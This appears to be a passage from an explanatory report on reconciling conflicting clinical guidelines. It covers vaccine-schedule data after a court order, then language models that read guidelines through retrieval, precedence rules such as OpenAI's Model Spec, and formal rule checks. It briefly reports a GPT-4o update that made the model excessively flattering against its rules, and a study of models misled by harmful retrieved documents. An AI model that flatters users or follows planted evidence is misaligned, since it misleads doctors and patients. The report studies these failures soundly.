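By January 2026, 28 states had announced that they no longer relied solely on the CDC for vaccine recommendations, according to CIDRAP News' *US states took divergent actions in absence of federal COVID vaccine guidance*. This matters for software because states, not the CDC, decide which vaccines children need for school. Legislators introduced more than 400 vaccine bills, but CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026) counted only nine that had become law by the end of July. None of the nine ended a state's childhood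 vaccine requirements.

### What the CDC's engineers changed

Version 4.65 of the CDSi data, released in August 2026, reversed earlier changes to the flu and MMRV rules because of the court order. The American Immunization Registry Association's page *Clinical Decision Support* lists the changes. The order probably suspended the votes against MMRV and against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative. The court issued the order in March, so a program that took its rules only from the CDC's files may have applied the suspended advice for months.

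The engineers kept the 2025–26 rules for flu, COVID-19 and RSV so that programs could still evaluate doses that patients had already received. This is sensible because withdrawing the advice shouldn't invalidate a dose that was correct when it was given.

They also added a field that labels each forecast as routine, high-risk or shared decision. A program that can only list a vaccine as due or not due will misrepresent the CDC's advice on COVID-19. The doctor may think every child should have the vaccine if the program lists it as due, and may never discuss it if the program leaves it out.

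### A second data file for the same logic

In September 2026, AIRA published alternative data for flu, RSV and COVID-19 in the 2026–27 season, based on recommendations from the AAP, the AAFP and two other medical societies. Programs run this data on the CDC's existing logic specification, which works because the logic and data are separate. The societies' advice on these vaccines still consists of ages, doses, intervals and risk groups, so AIRA didn't have to design a new way of calculating forecasts.

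The release lists every change from the CDC's version 4.65, so a registry's staff can easily see what they would be adopting. AIRA lets each jurisdiction or health system choose between the two sources. AIRA's data is already a small merged specification because it comes from four societies, so anyone adopting it should check how it handles cases where two of them differ.

AIRA hasn't published test cases for the society-based data. The CDC's tests can still show whether a program carries out the logic correctly, but they can't confirm the values that AIRA changed, which most need checking. If somebody typed 32 months instead of 23 as the upper age for routine COVID-19 vaccination, a program with correct logic would still apply the wrong age limit.

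A registry can run the CDC's test cases on both data files as a partial regression test. The answers should differ only where the societies disagree with the CDC, and any other difference suggests an accidental change. Where the answers are meant to differ, a clinician still has to work out the right ones from the societies' own text.

### Choosing an authority for each vaccine

The Immunization Calculation Engine (ICE), the open-source program whose developers had already declined to copy the CDC's grace period for one vaccine, takes a different approach. Its maintainer doesn't offer a choice of two complete schedules. It names the authorities behind each group of vaccines in ICE's default schedule, with an end date where it stopped following the CDC. HLN Consulting's *Clinical Guidelines* includes these entries:

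| Vaccine group | Authorities for ICE's default rules |
|---|---|
| Polio | CDC, AAP and AAFP |
| Measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) | AAP and AAFP; CDC through September 2025 |
| Hepatitis B | AAP and AAFP; CDC through November 2025 |
| Rotavirus | AAP and AAFP; CDC through December 2025 |
| HPV | AAP and AAFP; CDC through December 2025 |
| COVID-19, 2025–26 season | AAP and AAFP |
| Shingles | CDC and AAFP |

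Where the table names several current authorities, their recommendations agree. The end dates closely match the timing of the federal changes: September for the MMRV vote, November for the hepatitis B vote in early December, and December for the January schedule. Excluding travel vaccines, nine of the 19 groups have an end date.

This precedence rule applies to one vaccine at a time, which is better than a blanket rule because it preserves the large area of agreement. A doctor can see that the CDC and the societies still agree on polio, and an auditor can see when ICE's source for hepatitis B changed. But the table records HLN's choices and isn't a guide to current federal advice. While the court order stands, the CDC's rotavirus recommendation again matches the AAP's, although ICE lists the CDC's authority as having ended in December. If the January schedule came back into force, ICE's forecasts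 wouldn't change, but forecasts based on the CDC's data eventually would.

Organising the table by vaccine also causes a small problem with combination vaccines. The September vote concerned MMRV, which combines MMR and varicella, but ICE has an end date only under MMR. The varicella entry still names the CDC alongside the two societies. HLN may have had a good reason, but someone who read only the varicella entry wouldn't know that the committee had changed its advice on a vaccine containing varicella.

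HLN's choice affects doctors who may never have heard of ICE. PCC, which makes health record software for pediatric practices, uses ICE for its vaccine forecasts and clearly told its customers that they would therefore get advice in line with the AAP's (PCC, 2026). A practice in effect chooses which authority to follow when it buys its software.

### One child under three sets of rules

A hypothetical healthy girl, born in September 2014, gets her first dose of HPV vaccine in February 2026, at age 11. The January schedule is in effect, so her doctor tells her parents that she needs no more doses. She comes back in October 2026, at age 12. The table compares the January schedule, the older federal schedule that the court restored, and the AAP schedule.

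| Vaccine | Doses on her record | January 2026 federal schedule | Federal schedule under the court order | AAP schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMR | Two, at ages 1 and 5 | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| HPV | One, at age 11 | Complete | Second dose due | Second dose due |
| Meningococcal ACWY | None | Discuss with doctor | First dose due | First dose due |
| Influenza | Latest in October 2025, at age 11 | Discuss with doctor | This season's dose due | This season's dose due |

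She has no doses due and two vaccines to discuss under the January schedule, but she is due for three under either of the other schedules, and her medical history does not account for the difference.

Her HPV series was complete in February and became incomplete on 16 March, when the judge suspended the one-dose rule. Under the older rule, a healthy child who starts before age 15 needs two doses, usually six to 12 months apart, so her second was due in August. If a future committee brought the one-dose rule back, her series would be complete again without another injection. Her record needs only the dose and its date, as Petry recommended in 1993. If a clinic had stored "HPV complete" instead, its staff would have no easy way to know which patients to call back.

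The federal schedule now in force and the AAP's agree for this girl but differ for her one-year-old brother. If his pediatrician's software uses ICE, it will forecast a COVID-19 vaccine as due. If the state registry uses the CDC's data, it will list the same vaccine as a shared decision. His parents could reasonably conclude that one of the programs is broken, even though both may be working as intended.

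Coyle warned in March that whether a patient counts as "up to date" may depend on the system or jurisdiction, and that some systems can't run more than one schedule. For those systems, somebody has to pick a single schedule for all patients, including families who have just moved from a state that chose the other one. Systems that can run both still need a rule for which answer to display first.

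### What a change of data can't decide

The technical response took fairly little time and effort because the logic was separate from the data. The CDC could reverse a rule by changing a value, AIRA could publish different advice without writing a new engine, and a registry could compare the two files line by line. If each vendor had still been translating ACIP's prose by itself, a court order would have required all of them to revise their own code.

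The approach works best when a change fits the existing fields. In the August order, Trump also called for splitting the MMR vaccine into three injections and, where possible, giving vaccines at separate visits. Each new single vaccine could have its own entry in the data. A limit on how many vaccines a child should get in one visit may be harder to fit in, because it concerns everything due that day, not just one series.

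The data also can't determine what people do with a forecast. Suppose a registry sends reminder letters to the parents of every child with a vaccine due. The new category field can identify the shared decisions, but the registry's managers still have to decide whether those families get a letter and whether a child who hasn't had such a vaccine counts against a clinic's vaccination rate. Two states could load the same data and answer both questions differently.

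A clinic could follow the AAP on what to recommend and still need the CDC's schedule to work out who will pay. Many federal and state laws refer to ACIP or CDC recommendations, including laws on which vaccines most private insurers must cover and which ones pharmacists may give. Replacing one data file with the other would lose information the clinic needs, so it is safer to keep both and label each with its purpose.

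Occasionally even the CDC's position is uncertain. In June 2025, the new committee voted to recommend clesrovimab, an RSV antibody for infants. The court suspended that vote along with the rest, and the Congressional Research Service considers it unclear whether any federal recommendation for the drug remains, which could affect insurance coverage. The recommendation for nirsevimab, a similar product, is still in force. A data file normally has to include clesrovimab or leave it out, but neither choice resolves the legal question. The entry should therefore record that the recommendation's status is disputed and direct the doctor to nirsevimab.

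## Language models given several rulebooks

The vaccine programs could switch quickly from one authority's advice to another's because engineers had already turned the advice into ages, doses and intervals. Many newer systems skip that work and instead use a language model to read the guidelines as text and write advice for the patient the doctor describes. In November 2026 OpenAI began offering developers healthcare versions of its models that can search an index of medical evidence and cite what they find, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

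This removes the most laborious part of a merge, which is encoding the guidelines. But the model then has to make the decisions that encoders used to make. An encoding team decides once what "severe kidney failure" means and writes the answer down, whereas a model has to interpret the phrase again for each patient. It may draw the line at a filtration rate of 15 for one patient and 30 for the next, and the doctor sees only the final advice. The same problem arises when a guideline omits an exception or two panels disagree.

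Working from text has advantages too. It preserves the word "urgent", which an encoder might have dropped, and advice about exercise and appointments, which a pipeline built for drug rules discards. The model can also read the panel's reasons for a recommendation, which few encodings include.

### How retrieval can hide a conflict

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches a few relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The software first splits the guidelines into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then does the same with the question and fetches the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's.

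Suppose a patient with type 2 diabetes and kidney disease keeps feeling faint from low blood pressure. The doctor asks whether someone with diabetes and kidney disease should start an SGLT2 inhibitor, and doesn't mention the fainting. The similarities below are invented:

| Passage | Similarity to the question | Similarity to the closest other passage |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney guideline: recommend the drug | 0.91 | 0.95 |
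| Diabetes guideline: recommend the drug | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Kidney guideline, summary: recommend the drug | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Heart guideline: avoid the drug in symptomatic hypotension | 0.74 | 0.60 |

If the software fetches three passages, the model reads three recommendations for the drug and no warning. The doctor gets a confident answer with three accurate citations. Those passages don't contain the conflict, so a better model couldn't detect it from them, although it might still produce a warning based on its training or a question about blood pressure.

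One remedy is to penalise passages that repeat each other:

```
score = λ × similarity to the question
        - (1 - λ) × similarity to the closest other passage
```

When λ is 0.7, the heart passage scores 0.338 and the kidney summary 0.331, so the warning ranks third and reaches the model. When λ is 0.8, they score 0.472 and 0.514, so the warning drops out again. Whether the doctor sees the warning therefore depends on λ, which a programmer chose, probably without considering this patient.

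A conflict can also be hidden after the software has retrieved both guidelines, because the model may blend them. If one guideline sets a blood pressure target below 120 and another sets it below 130, the model might advise aiming for 120 to 130. Neither panel recommended that range, and a patient who stays within it will miss the stricter target.

The model's training data usually includes older editions of the same guidelines, and what it learned from them can also influence its answer, even when it is given the current edition.

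### Tests with outdated advice

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on current medical recommendations and invented "outdated" versions of them. They took 195 recommendations from diabetes and HIV guidelines and altered each one, for example by changing a diagnostic threshold. A language model wrote 11 patient scenarios for each current and outdated version, 4,290 in total. The seven models had to endorse or reject the advice in each scenario.

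GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated advice. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected 80% of the outdated advice, but it averaged at most about 60% on the two tasks, so it endorsed at most about 40% of the current advice. Much of the difference between these models reflects how readily they agree with advice rather than how well they know which edition is current.

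The researchers also counted contradictions. Among the pairs where a model endorsed at least one version, they calculated the share where it endorsed both. For two small models, retrieval alone made this worse:

| Model | No help | Retrieval | Retrieval and extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

This is surprising because the library held only current recommendations, so the software couldn't have retrieved an outdated one. Wu and colleagues suggest that a retrieved passage can make a model more likely to accept a flawed version that closely resembles it. For example, a scenario that gives a threshold of 7.0% may still share most of its words with a passage that gives 6.5%.

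The extra training helped a lot, but it used the same 195 pairs, and the researchers continued until the models got every pair right. The result shows that a model can learn a known list of changes and apply it to new patients, but not how it would handle next year's changes. The contradiction rates may also be too high. In 53 of the pairs only the strength of the advice changed, for example from "may consider" to "should recommend", and a doctor could reasonably accept both.

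### Tests with contradictory evidence

In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) studied how language models answer when the retrieved texts disagree. They used questions that patients might ask about 1,476 medicines, with official Australian leaflets as the correct answers. Five open models answered the questions from sets of five research abstracts. The researchers chose the abstracts that best matched the question, those that contradicted the others most, or those that contradicted them least. They scored the answers mainly by how many words each shared with the leaflet.

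| Abstracts given to the model | Average word-overlap score |
|---|---|
| Best match | 0.131 |
| Least contradictory | 0.118 |
| Most contradictory | 0.114 |

Javadi and colleagues report that contradictory abstracts lowered the score by 18.2% on average, but their scores for the five models give a fall of about 13%. Most of that fall also appears with the least contradictory abstracts, so it probably comes from using texts that match the question less well. The gap between the contradictory and least contradictory abstracts is a better measure of the harm from contradiction, and it is under 4%.

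Word overlap is also a poor measure of safety. An answer that correctly warned about a disagreement in the research would share few words with a leaflet that doesn't mention one. And the texts were abstracts, not guidelines, so two could seem to contradict each other because their studies involved different patients. The experiment shows that the choice of texts affects the answer, but it is weak evidence about how models handle disagreements between guideline panels.

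*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) gives clearer evidence that models follow the documents they are given. On neutrally worded health questions, three small models scored 86% to 95% without documents and 91% to 93% with helpful ones. With harmful documents, they scored 58% to 64%. Bad sources can therefore be worse than none, which is a good reason to choose and appraise sources as carefully for a language model as for an encoding.

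### A team of simulated specialists

Hospitals often bring specialists together to discuss a patient with several diseases. *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* tests whether language models benefit from doing the same. In the simplest setting, a model acting as a general practitioner wrote a treatment plan immediately. In another, it first listed the treatment goals and looked for conflicts. In the full version, it could then consult specialists, played by the same model, who argued for up to five rounds before a mediator stepped in.

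The researchers tried this with four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on four cases with answers prepared by clinicians. Listing goals and conflicts helped in some cases. One patient on warfarin needed treatment for a urinary infection, and her antibiotic interacted with the warfarin. Models that wrote a plan immediately didn't specify how to adjust the dose. Models that first looked for conflicts switched her to another antibiotic, which removed the interaction.

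Adding specialists made less difference, and the researchers concluded that a single agent did as well as a team. The one exception was a case in which a patient with a recent heart stent needed urgent lung surgery, and stopping his anti-clotting drugs risked blocking the stent. Only the team built on a Mistral model handled the temporary replacement drug well. It completed 5.5 of the six required actions, while the same model working alone completed three.

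In an earlier design, each specialist wrote a plan and the software combined them. The combined plans gave patients unnecessary drugs and created more conflicts, much like the plan Boyd and colleagues assembled from five guidelines. The final design called in specialists only for particular conflicts.

Most of the errors were omissions, some of which resulted from the scoring method. For the woman with an ulcer, a mini-stroke and osteoporosis, the reference answer contained three alternative plans, and the completeness score counted the actions in all of them. A model that proposed only the best plan would have lost points. This is fair if the system is meant to show a doctor every reasonable option, but it makes the models' plans look less complete than they were.

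The study's four cases are far too few to rank the models. Its prompts mentioned guidelines but didn't supply any, so the models had to rely on their training. The study therefore tests whether a model can spot a treatment conflict by itself. It doesn't test how well a model would reconcile two guidelines supplied in the prompt.

### What newer models change

Much stronger models have since replaced the ones that produced these results. Their exact scores are a poor guide to a system built today, as is GPT-5's low score in Xie and Du's comparison. But the underlying problem remains. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revised recommendations from 275 series of guidelines. They gave each model the updated text, so retrieval couldn't fail.

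The models recognised changes in the advice more often than they fully applied them. The gap was 20.1 percentage points in the strongest model. Qwen3-4B, a small model, recognised the revision in 90.8% of its responses and gave clinically correct advice in 80.2%, but fully incorporated the revision in only 58.5%. For example, a response might name the new drug but keep the old monitoring schedule.

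Two clinicians reviewed 300 responses and found 144 that didn't fully incorporate the revision. They judged 61 of those clinically incorrect, so more than half of the incomplete answers were still acceptable. Telling Qwen3-4B to give priority to the revised evidence made its advice correct more often and reduced the content left over from the old edition, but didn't significantly increase the share of complete answers. A precedence rule in the prompt is therefore worth including, but the answers still need to be checked.

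Outdated advice can be hard to notice because a model may support it with studies that justified it at the time. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in cancer care. One of its examples is sacituzumab govitecan, a drug for urothelial cancer that European urologists removed from their 2025 guideline after its US approval for that cancer was withdrawn. A doctor who checked a model's citations for the drug could find genuine trials and miss the withdrawal.

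### Rulebooks for the models themselves

Companies that build general models face a similar merging problem, because a model gets instructions from the company that trained it, the developer whose product it runs in and the person using it, and these can conflict. OpenAI publishes its rules for GPT models in the Model Spec. Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should act and why.

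Under the "chain of command" in OpenAI's Model Spec, every policy and instruction has an authority level, and the model should follow the one with higher authority when two conflict (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, March 2026).

| Kind of rule | What can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Nothing from a developer or user | Don't help build a bomb |
| User-level default | An explicit instruction | Be truthful and objective |
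| Guideline-level default | An instruction, or a preference implied by the context | Tone and style |

For instance, the defaults include a policy against abusing the user, but a user can override it by asking for a comic roast. The model refuses a request for help with a bomb because no user can override a hard rule.

OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec in October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The updated chain of command comes under faithfulness to human intent, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI puts more weight on good judgement in situations that the instructions don't cover. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new version similar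 to the old one in practice, but in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) he complains that many of the new examples have answers that several principles already support, so they don't help in hard cases. Test cases for a merged clinical specification have the same weakness if each patient falls under only one guideline.

The chain of command is a precedence rule of the "higher authority" kind, and like other such rules it can't settle a conflict between two principles at the same level. OpenAI tries to deal with some of these conflicts individually. For example, in the version described in March, OpenAI notes that "do not lie" can conflict with "be warm", and tells the model to be polite without telling white lies. This is much like a clinical team's recorded decision on a known conflict.

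The chain of command also cannot rank two medical guidelines. If a hospital's developer loads a kidney guideline and a heart guideline into one library, both have the same rank because they come from the same developer. The hospital still has to decide which takes priority, or tell the model to show the doctor both.

### Finding gaps by watching models disagree

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a way to find conflicts in such documents. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to favor one value over another, and collected answers from 12 leading models. Where the models disagreed strongly, violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common. The disagreements revealed contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and rules too coarse to distinguish good responses from poor ones.

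Clinical encoders would recognise all three problems. The contradictions occur within one rulebook, like those in the jaundice protocol. Encoders try to resolve ambiguous wording with the panel. The coarse rules resemble the diabetes guideline that called for two oral drugs without naming them.

A clinical team could use this method with little effort. It could give several models the same guidelines and test patients, then have clinicians start with the patients on whom the models disagree. The remaining cases could still contain errors, because models trained on similar text can all make the same mistake. Disagreement also doesn't prove there is a flaw, since the panel may have deliberately left room for different answers on a close decision.

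The figure of five to 13 times also comes from scenarios designed to make values conflict. It shows where to look for flaws in a specification, but doesn't indicate how often models break the rules in ordinary use.

### What carries over from the clinical record

Ranking sources and building tests from overlap conflicts are as useful for a language model as for a rule engine. The solver's three example patients for each conflict can be given to the model as short case descriptions. Each description should be worded in several ways, including one that leaves out the fact that matters, as the doctor's question about the patient who keeps fainting does.

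Some traceability remains, because a model can cite the exact passage behind its advice, which is more than CAREPATH's cards do. But a citation can't show a passage that the software never fetched. The system should therefore also list which guidelines it searched and where it found nothing on the question, so the doctor can see that the heart guideline wasn't used in the answer.

Other parts of the clinical method, such as decision tables, depend on a fixed list of conditions. A language model responds to anything in the text, including wording and irrelevant details, so nobody can list all the inputs and check that each has an answer.

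A model may also fail to follow a rule it has been given. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models keep to their developers' specifications, cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and KIberblick's *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) repeats this caveat in its report on the October version. OpenAI said in March that models can fall short because training lags behind the text, accidentally teaches the wrong behaviour, or fails to carry over to unusual situations.

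A language model can pass a test once and fail it the next time, so it is harder to test than a rule engine, which keeps passing until someone changes the rules, the data or the software. If a model breaks a rule in one of every 100 answers on average, and the errors are independent, its chance of passing 100 tests in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That chance falls to 5% at about 300 tests. For a conflict that could kill a patient, one failure in 100 may be too many, and the team needs thousands of runs to rule out rarer failures.

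The model may also change. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026 and plans to remove it in December. Developers who connect to a model directly often keep access for longer, but they will eventually have to switch and repeat the tests. If a doctor later asks about advice the old model gave, they may be unable to reproduce it.

### Formal rules beside the model

A team can combine a rule engine with a language model by using rules to control what the model reads. If a patient's record lists hypotension, the software can always fetch the warning about SGLT2 inhibitors, even if it matches the question poorly. It can also fetch the team's decision on that conflict, so the model doesn't have to resolve it again. This depends on the diagnosis being in the record, and the STOPP trial showed that it often isn't. A model could help by searching the doctor's notes for diagnoses that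 nobody coded.

In another design, the model translates text into rules and a solver applies them, as Xie and Du did for conflicts and Gupta and colleagues did for NICE's cancer guidelines. The solver's reasoning is exact, but its answer can still be wrong for the patient if the model misreads the patient's description.

Rules can also check the model's draft. The software extracts the drugs from the proposed plan, looks them up in an interaction database and sends the plan back if it finds a dangerous pair. This check would have caught the combination of warfarin and the antibiotic in any plan that kept it, without anyone encoding a guideline. It can catch only dangers that someone has listed. It also needs a severity threshold, or doctors will get a warning about almost every elderly patient.

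The main argument for adding formal rules is that they apply even when the model misses a problem. A ban on a particular combination of treatments, for example, still applies when the question is badly worded. The team can also show an auditor the rule, its source and the person who approved it. A model can produce a readable explanation, but it may omit what actually influenced the answer.

OpenAI makes a related argument for written rules, that intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. A more capable model may read the trials better than either panel did, but it still can't deduce from them whether a patient should accept a higher risk of bleeding to avoid a stroke. If nobody has written down how to make that choice, the model will make it anyway, and doctors will have no policy to examine or dispute.

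One argument for relying on the model's judgement is that formal rules handle exceptions badly. When a solver reports an overlap conflict between the SGLT2 rules, a good model can read both passages and recognise an ordinary contraindication. It can also respond to a combination of diseases that nobody wrote rules for, take account of a remark in the patient's notes, and use a new edition of a guideline on the day it appears.

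Formal rules also cost money to maintain, and they can fail. A changed code broke the amiodarone alert, for example, but might not have affected a model reading the drug's name in the record. OpenAI doesn't expect written rules to capture everything that matters, and thinks reliability will depend increasingly on skills such as communicating uncertainty and avoiding unpleasant surprises.

These arguments apply to different conflicts. A formal rule is easiest to justify when a mistake could do serious harm and the deciding facts are reliably in the record, as with two drugs that a patient must never take together. The model's judgement is more useful where the guidelines are vague or the relevant facts are in the notes, and where a doctor will read the advice before acting on it. As models improve, a team can check whether a rule is still needed by switching it off, running the system on test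 patients, and counting how many of the errors the rule used to prevent return.
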